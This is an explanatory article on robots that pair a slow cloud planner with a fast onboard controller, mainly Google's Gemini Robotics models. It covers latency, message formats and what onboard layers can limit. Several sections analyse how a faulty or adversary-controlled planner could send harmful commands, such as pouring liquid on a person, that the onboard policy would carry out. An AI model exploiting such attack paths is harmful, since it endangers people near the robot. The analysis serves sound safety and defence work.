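# Robots with a slow planning model and a fast onboard controller, and what the onboard part can limit

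## How robots split slow planning from fast motor control

A robot given a request such as "put the mug in the dishwasher" has to work out what the words mean in the room its cameras show, and it has to move a dozen or more joints, many times a second, without crushing the mug or hitting the person next to it. Many general-purpose robots now do both with two kinds of large neural network. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and outputs text. A vision-language-action model (VLA, or action model) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers commonly build a VLA by taking a VLM already trained on internet text and pictures and training it further on recordings of robots at work.

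Robots often divide the work between two networks. The planner, which is large and slow, interprets the scene and the request a few times a second or less. The onboard policy, a small, fast network on the robot, turns the planner's output into joint movements, sometimes 200 times a second. (In robotics, a "policy" is any function from what the robot senses to what it does next.) Engineers adopted this division to save time and computing. It also matters for safety, because a planner can make mistakes or an adversary can take it over, and the onboard policy may then be the last learned software between a bad message and the motors.

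### Why the large model does not do everything

The largest version of Google's *RT-2* (2023), the first model to be called a VLA, had 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far too many for a desktop machine or a graphics chip mounted on a robot. The researchers ran it as a cloud service on several of Google's own chips, and the robots queried it over the network. It ran at 1 to 3 Hz (times per second), and a 5-billion-parameter version ran at about 5 Hz. Small policies of the same period ran at around 50 Hz, as Han, Kim and Jang (2024) point out in *A Dual Process VLA*, but did worse in unfamiliar surroundings.

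Better chips have eased this limit but not removed it. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest speed a given network can reach on a given chip. On NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer that fits inside a robot, the estimates are 19 Hz for a VLA with 2.7 billion parameters, 3.9 Hz at 9.1 billion and 2.1 Hz at 16.7 billion. A version with 81 billion parameters would need about 160 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, more than Thor's 128 GB. Its estimated speed on the B100, a data-centre chip, is 9.6 Hz. These figures are upper bounds, and a well-tuned implementation that the team used as a check ran at 73 to 83% of the estimated speed.

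The usual way to work around a slow network is to have it predict a short sequence of future movements at once, called an action chunk. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) used chunks to control a pair of cheap arms. Each action in a chunk set target joint positions for one time step, and a simple controller inside each motor tracked its target. However, the robot executes the end of each chunk on old information, so the longer it goes between predictions, the later it reacts when something in the room changes.

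A very large model can still control a robot, and several groups had done this by the autumn of 2026. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, selected motion targets directly on RoboDojo, a public benchmark of manipulation tasks. Its average success rate over 2,100 trials was only 22.48%, but that was higher than the rate of any of the 40 public policies on the leaderboard. On RoboMME, a benchmark of tasks that need memory, the same model succeeded in 737 of 800 episodes, according to *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026). It needed only about 9.5 calls per episode because it chose waypoints for the gripper and other software handled the motion between them. Direct control struggled on tasks where fingers have to coordinate their contacts inside the hand, and *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of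 GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) also lists delay as a practical constraint.

The strongest counterexample is *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which attached a newly trained action network to a VLM of 552 billion parameters. The system took a median of 216 ms to produce an action chunk in simulation and 384 ms, including network delay, on a real two-armed robot. Despite this delay, the robot plugged in a phone charger in 9 of 10 trials, against 4 of 10 when a 2-billion-parameter VLM replaced the larger one, and finished sooner. But the model occupied four H200 data-centre chips, so the old claim still holds in a narrower form. The largest models do not fit on the robot, and their output arrives late enough that something faster has to control the motion in between.

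### System 1, System 2 and the first designs

Robotics borrowed the terms "System 1" and "System 2" from psychology. Dual-process theory, which Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book made widely known, distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In a robot, System 1 is the onboard policy and System 2 is the planner. The analogy is loose, and it is misleading about safety in one respect. In Han and colleagues' summary of the psychology, System 2 can override System 1's responses. In the robots, System 1 computes the movement after receiving the planner's message, so any veto would have to happen in System 1 or below it, and designers train System 1 to follow the planner.

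Two designs from October 2024 set the pattern for this split. DP-VLA, by Han and colleagues, placed OpenVLA, an open action model with 7 billion parameters, above a small policy. OpenVLA ran once per instruction, on the first camera image, and passed 4,096 numbers from its internal layers to the small policy, which reused them at every step until the instruction changed. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the pair took 0.030 seconds per step, compared with 0.253 for OpenVLA alone. It succeeded in 57% of attempts, compared with 48% for the small policy without OpenVLA's features. *HiRT*, by Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024), kept its large vision-language model (VLM) running and updated the numbers it passed to the small policy. The robot reached 9.8 Hz and caught slowly moving objects in 75% of attempts, compared with 4.1 Hz and 48% for a VLM that output the movements itself. When the VLM ran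 on every sixth step instead of every step, success on familiar tasks fell from 94% to 63%, even though the team had trained the small policy with out-of-date images.

Papers disagree on which later systems count as dual systems. *OpenHelix* (2025) applies a criterion that excludes NVIDIA's GR00T N1, while *Libra-VLA* (2026) lists it as a dual system. Readers can therefore learn very little about how a product works from the words "System 1" in its announcement.

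### How fast each part runs, and where

The speed of each part and its location are separate choices, though accounts of these robots often merge them. Jiang and colleagues distinguish three locations: on the robot, on a nearby server that the robot reaches by cable or radio, and in the cloud. Any combination of speeds and locations is possible. RT-2 was one model running at one speed in the cloud. Figure's humanoid controller, Helix, has two models that run at different speeds, both on the robot. *VbotNav-0* (2026), a navigation system, runs the slow part in the cloud and the fast part on the robot.

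Where the planner runs matters for safety because a remote planner depends on a network link, which can fail, slow down or come under attack. RT-2's service could also serve several robots at once, so one fault in it could have affected all of them.

Splitting a model between a server and the robot does not always make it faster. Jiang and colleagues modelled a split in which the large part runs on the server, the action network runs on the robot, and the server sends the intermediate results that the action network needs. In most of their cases this was slower than running everything on the robot, since the download alone took 258 ms on a 5G connection. The result depends on how much data the server sends. DP-VLA's 4,096 numbers, at two bytes each, come to about 8 kB, which the same 5G link would transfer in a fraction of a millisecond on top of its basic delay of 10 ms.

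If a planner sends 8 messages a second to a controller running at 200 Hz, close to the rates Figure publishes for Helix, the controller takes 200 / 8 = 25 steps per message, one every 5 ms. It can correct for a sliding mug if it reads its own cameras and joint sensors at each step, but not if it only plays back a precomputed sequence of actions.

Delay is the time from the camera image to the movement that depends on it. Google gives about 250 ms for Gemini Robotics. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 12.5 cm in that time, which is more than the width of a mug. If each message arrives 250 ms after its image and a new one comes every 125 ms, the image behind the current message is between 250 and 375 ms old. In 375 ms, the hand travels almost 19 cm.

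A robot can get predictions at a high rate even when each one is based on an old image. On the worst connection that Jiang and colleagues modelled, a 4G link to a distant data centre, a robot that waits for each answer before sending the next request gets 3.7 predictions a second. Overlapping the requests raises that to 50.5 a second, but each prediction is still based on an image 273 ms old.

### What the planner sends

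A planner message is whatever the planner passes to the fast controller. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) lists eight kinds of intermediate output, including program code and images of the desired result. Most of the messages that Google, NVIDIA and Figure have described take one of four forms, and the message for the same household task looks quite different in each.

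| Planner message | "Put the mug in the dishwasher" | Left to the fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vector: a list of numbers that carries meaning between two networks | Some thousands of numbers, none of which stands for "mug" | Every movement, from the numbers and its own sensors |
| Text instruction | "Pick up the blue mug by its handle", then "set it on the top rack" | Every movement, from the sentence and its own sensors |
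| Tool call: a request to run a named function with stated arguments | `pick("blue mug")`, then `place("top rack")` | Whatever the function does, including any check on its arguments |
| Action chunk | 50 successive sets of joint targets for two arms, 700 numbers in all | Tracking the targets |

A person or a simple rule can check a sentence or a tool call before the robot moves, but neither can directly check a latent vector. *Libra-VLA* criticises existing dual systems for this. Another survey, *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), treats the lack of a readable intermediate output as the main difference between dual-system models and hierarchical ones.

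Readable messages take longer to produce, though. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), a language model that wrote instructions for a frozen action model cut the rate of replanning from 14.7 to 3.6 Hz, mostly because it generates text one piece at a time. Designers who want faster replanning therefore have a reason to use messages that people cannot check. Even a readable message shows only what the planner requested, and the onboard policy may move the robot differently.

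*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes HyperVLA, which goes further than any design in the table. Its large network generates the parameters of the small onboard network, and so sends it the policy itself.

### Reachable behaviour

Write the onboard policy as a function

a = π(o, m),

where o is what the robot observes, m is the planner message and a is the resulting movement. DP-VLA and HiRT both have this form. Now hold the scene o fixed and let m range over M, every message that the onboard part will accept. The reachable behaviour in that scene is the set

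R(o) = { π(o, m) : m ∈ M }.

A robot may also pass each movement through a filter F, such as a speed cap. The planner can then cause only the movements in { F(π(o, m)) : m ∈ M }. The onboard part limits the planner only if this set contains no movement that would be harmful in that scene. Otherwise, some message produces a harmful movement. Harm often takes more than one movement, such as lifting a pan and then tilting it over someone's arm, so the test should cover the sequences of movements that a series of messages can produce.

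An onboard part that only replays action chunks has a reachable set as large as the joints allow, so only the filter can provide protection. An onboard policy that ignores the planner's message m makes only one movement per scene, so no planner can misuse it, but the planner is also useless. Real designs fall between these extremes, and their makers work to increase the planner's influence. When Zhang and colleagues removed the extra layers that feed the planner's numbers into HiRT's small policy, average success on five familiar kitchen tasks fell from 80.8% to 64.2%. The same influence also lets a bad message make the movement worse.

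How thoroughly a tester can check the set depends on M. A tester can try every call when there are five functions and a short list of permitted arguments, but can only sample when there are thousands of continuous numbers. Finding one harmful movement in a sample proves that the onboard part does not exclude it, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the onboard part excludes harmful movements.

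The test also doesn't distinguish between causes of a bad message. A faulty planner makes its own mistakes, such as taking a bottle of bleach for a bottle of milk. An adversary can also cause bad messages, either by compromising the planner or by tampering with the connection. The same m produces the same movement in all three cases, because π(o, m) doesn't depend on where m came from. Cryptographic signatures would let the robot reject messages that were changed on the way, but not those from a faulty or compromised planner, which carry valid signatures. The likely messages do differ between cases. A faulty planner produces the errors that its training makes likely, while an adversary can look for the worst message in M, so tests on ordinary mistakes may miss the messages that matter most.

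### Four questions for any design

Published descriptions rarely give enough detail to compute R(o), but the answers to four questions go a long way towards estimating it.

1. Where does the planner run? The answer fixes whether there is an outside link to fail or to attack, and how many robots share one planner.

2. What crosses to the onboard part? This determines M, and with it whether a person or a rule can inspect a message before the robot moves.

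3. What happens when the message is late? The onboard part may stop, finish its current chunk or go on using the last message. *VbotNav-0* reuses the latest cloud guidance while the onboard part takes in fresh observations. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) the robot ranks candidate movements with the help of predictions that may come from a nearby server. If these are too old or the link fails, it falls back on movements that it proposes locally and passes them through a safety filter on board.

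4. What happens when the message is wrong? Protection here can come from the onboard policy, from a filter, or from a safety-rated function, meaning a stop or limit that engineers build and certify to work whatever the main software commands. Makers have published least on this question, and a good answer to the one about lateness does not carry over. *VbotNav-0* hands missing or invalid guidance to a supervisory rule, but a well-formed route to the wrong place is neither missing nor invalid.

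## Gemini Robotics in 2025: a cloud model with a small decoder on the robot

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics is one action model split in two, with most of it in the cloud and the last stage on the robot. *Gemini Robotics* (March 2025), a technical report, describes the design and remains the clearest published case of such a split. Google's robotics team states where each part runs and how long a full cycle takes, but publishes little about the messages between the parts and nothing about what the robot does when a message is late or wrong.

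The team built two models on Gemini 2.0, Google's general-purpose model at the time. Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning") is a VLM that answers questions about physical scenes and can plan tasks. Gemini Robotics is the action model. Its training data included web documents, code, images, video and thousands of hours of robot demonstrations. People recorded the demonstrations over 12 months by remotely operating two-armed ALOHA 2 robots.

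### From camera image to movement

Gemini Robotics-ER can take seconds to answer, so the team distilled it by training a faster model to imitate it. The faster model, which the team calls the backbone, still runs in the cloud, while an action decoder runs on the robot's own computer.

A cycle starts when the backbone receives camera images and a text instruction, such as "fold the dress". The backbone responds in under 160 ms. The decoder turns the response into an action chunk, which the robot carries out at an effective rate of 50 actions a second. Getting from raw images to a finished chunk takes about 250 ms, so at least 90 ms goes on steps other than the backbone's response, presumably including the decoder's computation. The team does not break this time down by step, and it is unclear whether the 160 ms includes the trip over the network.

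At 50 actions a second, the arms carry out 12 or 13 actions during each 250 ms cycle. If the robot sends each request only when the previous answer arrives, a chunk based on an image from time zero arrives at 250 ms and has to last until 500 ms, so its final movements are based on an image half a second old. Overlapping the requests would reduce that age towards 250 ms but not below it. *Gemini Robotics* gives neither the length of a chunk nor the number of requests per second, so the actual age is unknown.

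The team doesn't explain how the decoder hides the delay, writing only that it "compensates for the latency of the backbone". Chunking explains why the motion looks smooth, since the robot always has its next few movements ready and never has to pause for the cloud. Reacting to change is harder, and the decoder could handle it in at least two ways. It could skip the part of the chunk that is already out of date when it arrives, which keeps the movements on schedule but adds no new information. Or it could read the robot's cameras and joint sensors while decoding and correct for whatever has changed. The team doesn't report a reaction time for the decoder alone, so outsiders can't tell which method it uses.

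### The comparison with models on a local workstation

The team compared Gemini Robotics with two models that ran on an RTX 4090 (a desktop graphics card) in a workstation beside the robot. One was its own version of π0, an open action model built on a small VLM. The other was a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and refines it into a movement. Both learned from the same mix of data as Gemini Robotics. For each trial, the team ran the models one after another in random order so that changes in lighting, motor wear or network delay would not favour one.

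| Test | Size | Gemini Robotics | Local models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks, no extra training | 20 tasks | Above 80% success on half of them | Zero on some of the hardest, such as wrapping a wire around headphones |
| Precise instructions | 25 instructions in 5 scenes | Ahead where objects were new | π0 beat the diffusion policy but failed with unfamiliar objects |
| Changed scenes, wording or objects | 85 tasks | Ahead on all three kinds of change | Near-total failure on some changes, such as a new language |
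| Long tasks, after extra training | 6 tasks, 20 trials each (12 for a spelling game) | 79% on average | Competitive on the 3 easier tasks |
| Short new tasks, up to 100 demonstrations | 8 tasks, 10 trials per result | Above 70% on 7 tasks | π0 slightly ahead on 2 tasks |

The team shows most per-task rates only in charts, and for the first three tests it says only that it ran "multiple trials" per task. The most striking result is that the specialised model packed a lunch box, a task that takes over two minutes, in all 20 attempts. That is a small sample, since a robot that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of 20 successes in a row.

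A mostly remote model beat local ones on table-top work despite a delay of 250 ms. These results do not show how much the cloud contributed, because the models differed in design, in what they had learned before training on robot data, and in where they ran. The team also does not report the local models' delay. A cleaner test would run one model in both places, or add an artificial delay to a local one. The team credits the more powerful backbone for the gains, but says that this is partly speculation. The backbone was not enough by itself. When the team trained Gemini Robotics on the six long tasks without first training it on the broad set of robot demonstrations, it succeeded at none of them.

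Google's later results suggest that the cloud added little on this kind of task. In June 2025 the company released Gemini Robotics On-Device, an action model that runs entirely on the robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* reports that the on-device model "performed similarly" to the cloud-based model on generalisation and following instructions.

The choice of tasks probably also made the delay look less harmful than it is. The named tasks involve clothes, folders, grapes and toy bricks that stay still until the robot touches them. In the card game the robot waits for a person to play, but it never has to catch or follow anything that moves by itself. HiRT's tests with slowly moving objects are closer to the kind of test that would show how much a quarter-second delay hurts performance.

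### What crosses the network

*Gemini Robotics* does not specify the format of the message from the backbone to the decoder. Its appendix describes the action model's output as "text about robot actions", so perhaps the backbone writes out rough movements as text and the decoder refines them. But the phrase may just be a loose description of the whole model, whose output the main text gives as action chunks. The message could equally be a latent vector. The description of *Safari SDK*, Google DeepMind's software kit for outside testers, mentions an "interface with model servers" but does not set out the messages either.

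One variant of Gemini Robotics reasons about a movement before making it, which makes it easier to inspect. The team trained this variant by fine-tuning the model on relabelled demonstrations, and extended the decoder to convert the results of the reasoning into movements. The reasoning includes a path for each arm over the next second, which a person can see drawn on the camera image. In 100 trials across eight unfamiliar tasks, such as finding the sushi after a request for "the Japanese fish delicacy", this variant succeeded much more often than the ordinary model.

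The team presents readable paths as a benefit for interpretability. These paths could also improve safety, because a simple program on the robot could reject any that enter a forbidden area. The team doesn't describe such a check, and doesn't say whether the decoder receives anything besides the path or how closely the arms follow it.

It is also unclear what happens when the connection drops. Once the current chunk runs out, the robot could freeze, hold its position with the motors powered, or repeat something. Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, said the original model uses a hybrid approach that lets it operate on the device and in the cloud, according to The Verge's *Google DeepMind’s optimized AI model runs directly on robots*. That might mean that the onboard half can keep going alone for a while, or only that one half runs in each place. The second reading seems likelier,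 because Google DeepMind (2025) recommended the On-Device model for places with "intermittent or zero connectivity", which it would have had less reason to do if the cloud version already worked well there.

### If the decoder only translates

In the published description, the backbone receives the instruction and the decoder converts the backbone's output into robot actions. Nothing suggests that the decoder has a separate goal. The consequences below are inferences from that design, which Google neither stated nor tested in the March report.

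A decoder that isn't given the user's request can't check the backbone's messages against it. If a user asks for a mug on the shelf and the message instead drives the arm towards the user, the decoder can't detect the mismatch. The robot could then do anything the decoder learned to produce for any message the backbone could send, so the decoder would be a poor safeguard against a faulty or compromised backbone.

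Training might somewhat narrow the set of movements the decoder can produce. The decoder learned from movements human operators chose, so it may be bad at producing ones no operator would make. But many harmful movements are ordinary ones made in the wrong place. For example, one task in the report is squeezing dressing from a bottle onto a salad, and squeezing a harmful liquid onto someone's hand takes almost the same motion.

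The decoder may also take camera input directly, and it may have learned to steer around obstacles. This would help prevent some clumsy errors. But there is little reason to expect it to block the effects of a harmful message, since its training presumably rewarded it only for matching the demonstrated movement.

The safety training that the team describes is on the cloud side. Google trained Gemini 2.0 to avoid harmful conversation, and the robotics models inherit this. The team also trained Gemini Robotics-ER to judge whether an instruction is dangerous, for example pouring boiling liquid into a bin. The reported safety tests score the answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini Robotics-ER give to such questions, not the action model's movements. An adversarial prompt lowered the scores, though further training and written rules reduced the drop. Any caution that survived distillation would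 be in the cloud backbone, where it might help against an honest mistake but would do nothing once an adversary controlled the backbone's messages.

### Low-level safety controllers

The team lists avoiding obstacles, staying inside a workspace, keeping balance and limiting contact forces as physical safety tasks for the lowest levels of a robot's control system, which handle them with established engineering methods. It writes that, depending on the hardware and surroundings, action models such as Gemini Robotics need to be connected to such controllers, and that its earlier research prototyped these connections. *Gemini Robotics* does not describe which limits, if any, were active on the robots in its experiments.

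Force limits are also hard to set for a general-purpose robot. In one test of Gemini Robotics, adapted to a pair of Franka industrial arms, the robot had to fit a timing belt around pulleys, which required pulling a handle with roughly 40 N. A limit below 40 N would make that task impossible, but a limit that allows 40 N everywhere would also let the robot push a person that hard. Builders can vary the limit by location or by whether people are present, but then the robot needs a reliable way to detect them. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that stop work when a person enters their area, but warns that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

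Some harmful actions would stay within any force limit. The team's examples include putting a soft toy on a hot stove and serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. The team calls the ability to avoid such actions "semantic action safety", and it depends on knowing what the objects are. In this design that knowledge comes mainly from the cloud backbone, so a low-level controller cannot make up for losing it.

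### Where the Gemini Robotics 2 action model runs

Google announced a new generation of Gemini Robotics models on 30 July 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) introduced the main action model (Gemini Robotics 2), a reasoning model (Gemini Robotics ER 2) and a lighter action model (Gemini Robotics On-Device 2). She describes only the On-Device version as optimised to run locally, and says it was built to work without network delay or an internet connection. She does not state where the main action model runs. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, makes the same distinction and does not give the main model's location either.

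At least part of the main model most likely still runs off the robot, as in 2025, because otherwise Google would have little reason to advertise a separate version for robots without a network connection. The backbone could be in Google's cloud or on a server in the same building, and the split between backbone and decoder may have moved or disappeared.

Where the model runs matters more now than it did in 2025, because the new model controls a whole humanoid. In Parada's example, Apptronik's Apollo 2 walks to a table, picks up a watering can and carries it to a shelf. A walking robot cannot wait 250 ms for each balance correction, so some fast controller on the robot presumably keeps it upright whatever the main model does. If the connection fails, an arm on a table can usually just stop, but a humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall on someone. Its onboard software therefore has to finish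 the step and reach a stable stance without the cloud.

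## Gemini Robotics ER: a cloud planner that calls an action model

Google has not published the format of the messages between the two halves of Gemini Robotics. In September 2025 it added a separate planner above its action model. The planner calls the action model much as a chatbot calls a search engine, and its requests are plain sentences that a person can read before the robot moves. But the planner also judges whether a step is finished and whether it is dangerous, so a faulty planner can both issue a bad command and approve it.

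### The action model as a tool

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes the two models. The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, is a vision-language model that the team calls the orchestrator. It talks to the user, looks things up with digital tools such as web search, divides the task into steps, and watches the robot to decide when to start the next step. For each step, it calls the action model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, as a tool with a sentence as the argument, and the action model turns that instruction into movement.

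The action model accepts free-form text, so the set of possible messages, M, contains every sentence the planner can write, which is too many to test in full.

Google released ER 1.6, an intermediate version of the planner, in April 2026 and ER 2 on 30 July. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner that can hand movement over to any action model. Developers declare action models, navigation software or other functions as tools, then stream video and audio to the planner. The planner builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash and outputs only text, according to its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026). Developers reach it through Google's online services, so it runs in the cloud.

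ER 2 can plan the next step while the robot carries out the current one, so the robot need not stop to wait for a plan. It does this over the Live API, which streams data continuously in both directions. ER 2 can also direct several robots. In Google's example, an Apollo 2 humanoid and a two-armed Franka robot share a job, so a single planning error can affect both. The planner does not need a learned action model. With Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, it calls the robot's existing functions for walking and gripping.

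### Packing a suitcase, call by call

The 1.5 team explains the design with the request "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London". The table follows a jacket through the system. The quoted instructions come from the team's example, and the last row applies its general description of the planner to the jacket.

| Who acts | What it sends | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| User | "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London" | The goal, and whether the planner may open the travel itinerary |
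| Planner | Requests for the itinerary and the weather forecast | Which facts it needs |
| Planner | Nothing yet; it writes a plan | Which clothes suit the weather |
| Planner | To the action model: "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" | Which step to start now |
| Action model | To itself: "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" | How to divide the step into pieces lasting a few seconds |
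| Action model | To itself: "move the gripper to the left"; then movements to the arms | The path and the grip |
| Planner, watching the video | The next instruction, or a new attempt | Whether the jacket is in the suitcase |

The action model also does some planning of its own. With "thinking" switched on, it writes short notes in ordinary language before it moves, which makes the robot's next movements easier for a person to predict. In one run, the Apollo humanoid was packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The action model, working without a separate planner, then wrote a note to pick up the bottle with the left hand.

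An action model that can recover a dropped bottle understands much more of the scene than the decoder in the first Gemini Robotics appeared to. It might also be able to notice that an instruction is dangerous. The safety scores in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* are for the planner, so they don't show whether the action model would decline such an instruction.

The planner can supervise the robot closely if it asks for a few centimetres of movement at a time, but each request takes time. If it asks the action model to pack a jacket, the model makes a long series of movements before the planner has a finished result to judge. *LEASH* (2026), a study of safety in robots that language models control, concludes that long skills like this speed robots up but are harder to supervise.

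### Deciding when a step is finished

The 1.5 team tested the whole system on eight long tasks with ALOHA and Franka robots. Several required a web search, for example to find out which foods suit someone with a nut allergy. One, putting blocks in a drawer, had nine distinct steps. The action model alone scored at most 44% on task progress. With ER 1.5 as the planner, the score was often close to 80%. The team also ran the same action model with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the planner, a general-purpose model without the extra training in physical reasoning, and sorted the failures by cause.

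| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model could not do the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

The better planner halved the failure rate to 22%, but planning and timing errors still account for 13 of those 22 percentage points. Failures of the action model also fell, from 13% to 9%, although both systems used the same one. ER 1.5 may have written instructions that were easier to carry out, or the difference may be chance.

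Timing errors accumulate over the steps of a task, although they look like the smallest problem in the table. If the 4% error rate is per step, as the table's label suggests, and the errors are independent, a nine-step task has a 31% chance of at least one step ending at the wrong time.

Google measured two skills behind this judgement in ER 2. The first is progress classification, in which the model looks at a video frame and places the task in one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. ER 2 chose the right band for 57.4% of frames, while random guessing would score 20% if the bands were equally common. Google also reports that ER 2 beat competing frontier models.

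How serious those errors are depends on their size, which Hansen and Xu do not give. Placing a task that is 81% complete in the 60–80% band does no harm, but mistaking a task that is 30% complete for one that is 90% complete could make the planner move on far too early. Voting over several frames would help less than it might seem to, since neighbouring frames look almost the same and the model is likely to misread them in the same way. Even if the model always chose the right band, the planner could not tell from the band alone whether a step is done, because the top band includes both a light bulb that is nearly tight and one that is fully tight.

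The second skill, moment finding, is closer to that decision. The model picks the video frame in which an event occurs, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. ER 2 reached 91.3% accuracy, and its choices were off by 0.96 seconds on average. The text of the announcement does not specify how close a choice must be to count as accurate.

An error of a second hardly matters when a robot is putting a jacket in a suitcase, but it does when the robot is pouring. In 0.96 seconds, a kettle that pours 50 ml a second would deliver 48 ml, about a quarter of a small cup, and a hand moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 48 cm. The average may also include a few large misses. If the 0.96-second average and the 91.3% accuracy come from the same clips, and the accurate choices were off by 0.3 seconds on average, the others must have been off by nearly 8 seconds on average.

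The 0.96 seconds is a timing error in a video and doesn't include the time the model takes to reply. On a live robot, the reply time adds to this error unless the planner predicts the event before it happens. ER 2 can reasonably decide when to start the next step, but anything that must happen within a fraction of a second needs a faster controller on the robot.

The planner's judgement also matters more when the action model fails more often. Hansen and Xu list tightening a light bulb and tying a rubbish bag among the tasks that ER 2 can verify. According to a summary of the release on gmagazine, the Gemini Robotics 2 action model screwed in a bulb in 36% of attempts and tied a bag in 44%. At a 36% success rate, a planner that overlooked one failure in ten would approve about 6 failed attempts in every 100. For unscrewing a bulb, which the action model managed 92% of the time, the same planner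 would approve fewer than one failed attempt in 100.

### On-Device, an action model without a network

Gemini Robotics On-Device (June 2025) is small enough to run on the robot and, unlike the decoder in the first Gemini Robotics, is a complete action model. It takes a text instruction, camera images and readings from the robot's joints, and outputs movements as numbers.

The smaller on-device model performs somewhat worse than the cloud model. *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) compares the two on seven dexterous tasks, such as zipping a lunch box, after training each model on fewer than 100 demonstrations. The cloud model succeeded in about 80% of attempts, the on-device model in about 68%, and the best earlier on-device model in about 53%. The gap between the cloud and on-device models is wider than their "similar" results on general tasks would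 suggest.

On-Device 2 followed in July 2026. The main advance Google reports is in learning to control new robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card, compares the two versions after extra training on robots new to both. Success rose with the hours of data per task, and the figures below are for the least and the most data.

| Robot | On-Device 2 | First On-Device |
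|---|---|---|
| SO101, a low-cost arm | 6.7% to 53.3% | 0% to 6.7% |
| Dexmate | 24.4% to 75.6% | 13.3% to 33.3% |

In announcing the new models, Parada says the training needs a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. The improvement is large, but it's hard to tell how precise the figures are because the card's text doesn't include the number of trials. The SO101 percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each could come from as few as 15 attempts. Even the best-trained version failed on nearly half of the SO101 attempts.

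In its safety testing, Google tracked collision rates, quality of motion and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions on particular robots, but the card gives no results. The tests mostly covered stationary two-armed robots. Google treats the risks of robots that move around or control their whole body as outside the model's scope. The model also struggles with tasks unlike its training and with robots that have many joints.

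Google notes in the card that the model avoids the usual risks of harmful text because it outputs only physical actions. For the same reason, it can't explain a refusal or ask what the user meant.

### Putting On-Device beneath the cloud planner

Google recommends pairing its on-device models with ER, and ER 2 can call any action model, so the combination is possible. However, neither on-device model card reports a test of the pair, and the 1.5 results do not apply to it because those tests used a different action model.

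With this pairing, the robot would need the network only for its next instruction, not for its movements. It could keep correcting its grip from new images during a delay of several seconds. If the connection dropped, the action model would still have its last instruction, such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", and could probably finish that step. Its behaviour after that is undocumented. With no planner to declare the step complete, the robot might stop, hover over the suitcase or try to pack the jacket again.

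Where the action model runs would also affect what an adversary could do from the cloud. If its backbone runs there too, someone who controls Google's service could control both the planner and the messages that drive the decoder. With On-Device on the robot, that person could send only sentences, and the robot would turn them into movement with a model they had not altered. That narrows the attack, though perhaps not by much, because an action model learns to do what the sentence says. An adversary who wants the robot to pour something on someone can ask for it in words.

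In 2025 Parada wrote that Google handles semantic safety through the Live API, an online service. But the on-device models are meant for places without a reliable connection. A robot that lost its connection to the planner there would have to either stop or keep working without the layer that recognises dangerous requests, and Google does not say which it recommends.

### Where judgement about harm sits

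For its on-device models, Google DeepMind uses an ER model for semantic judgement, low-level controllers to handle collisions, balance and force, and hardware-specific safety mechanisms beneath them. It compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together stop most accidents.

Low-level controllers still cannot tell what an object is, and the planner learns about a collision late and through a camera. Google's own benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, covers the kind of knowledge that only the planner has. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built it from reports by American hospital emergency departments and from the safety rules for industrial robots. It has three parts:

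- In 319 written scenarios, a model names the likely injury and predicts whether a proposed action would make it more or less likely. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging the effect of an action was 74%.
- In 287 generated videos, a model picks the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.75 seconds on average, and within half a second in 56% of the videos.
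- In 164 generated images, a model has to point only at objects that satisfy a stated limit, such as a maximum weight. The models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

These results are a year old, and planners have improved since. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 beats ER 1.6 and other frontier models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby, though they show the scores only in a chart. The pattern across the three parts will probably hold longer than the exact scores. Models were better at describing a danger than at judging how an action would affect it, and they did worst when they had to combine a robot's physical limits with what they saw. A planner has to do both of these harder tasks each time it calls an action model. Jindal and colleagues also found that smaller, faster models generally scored lower, which counts against moving the planner onto the robot to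 avoid depending on the network.

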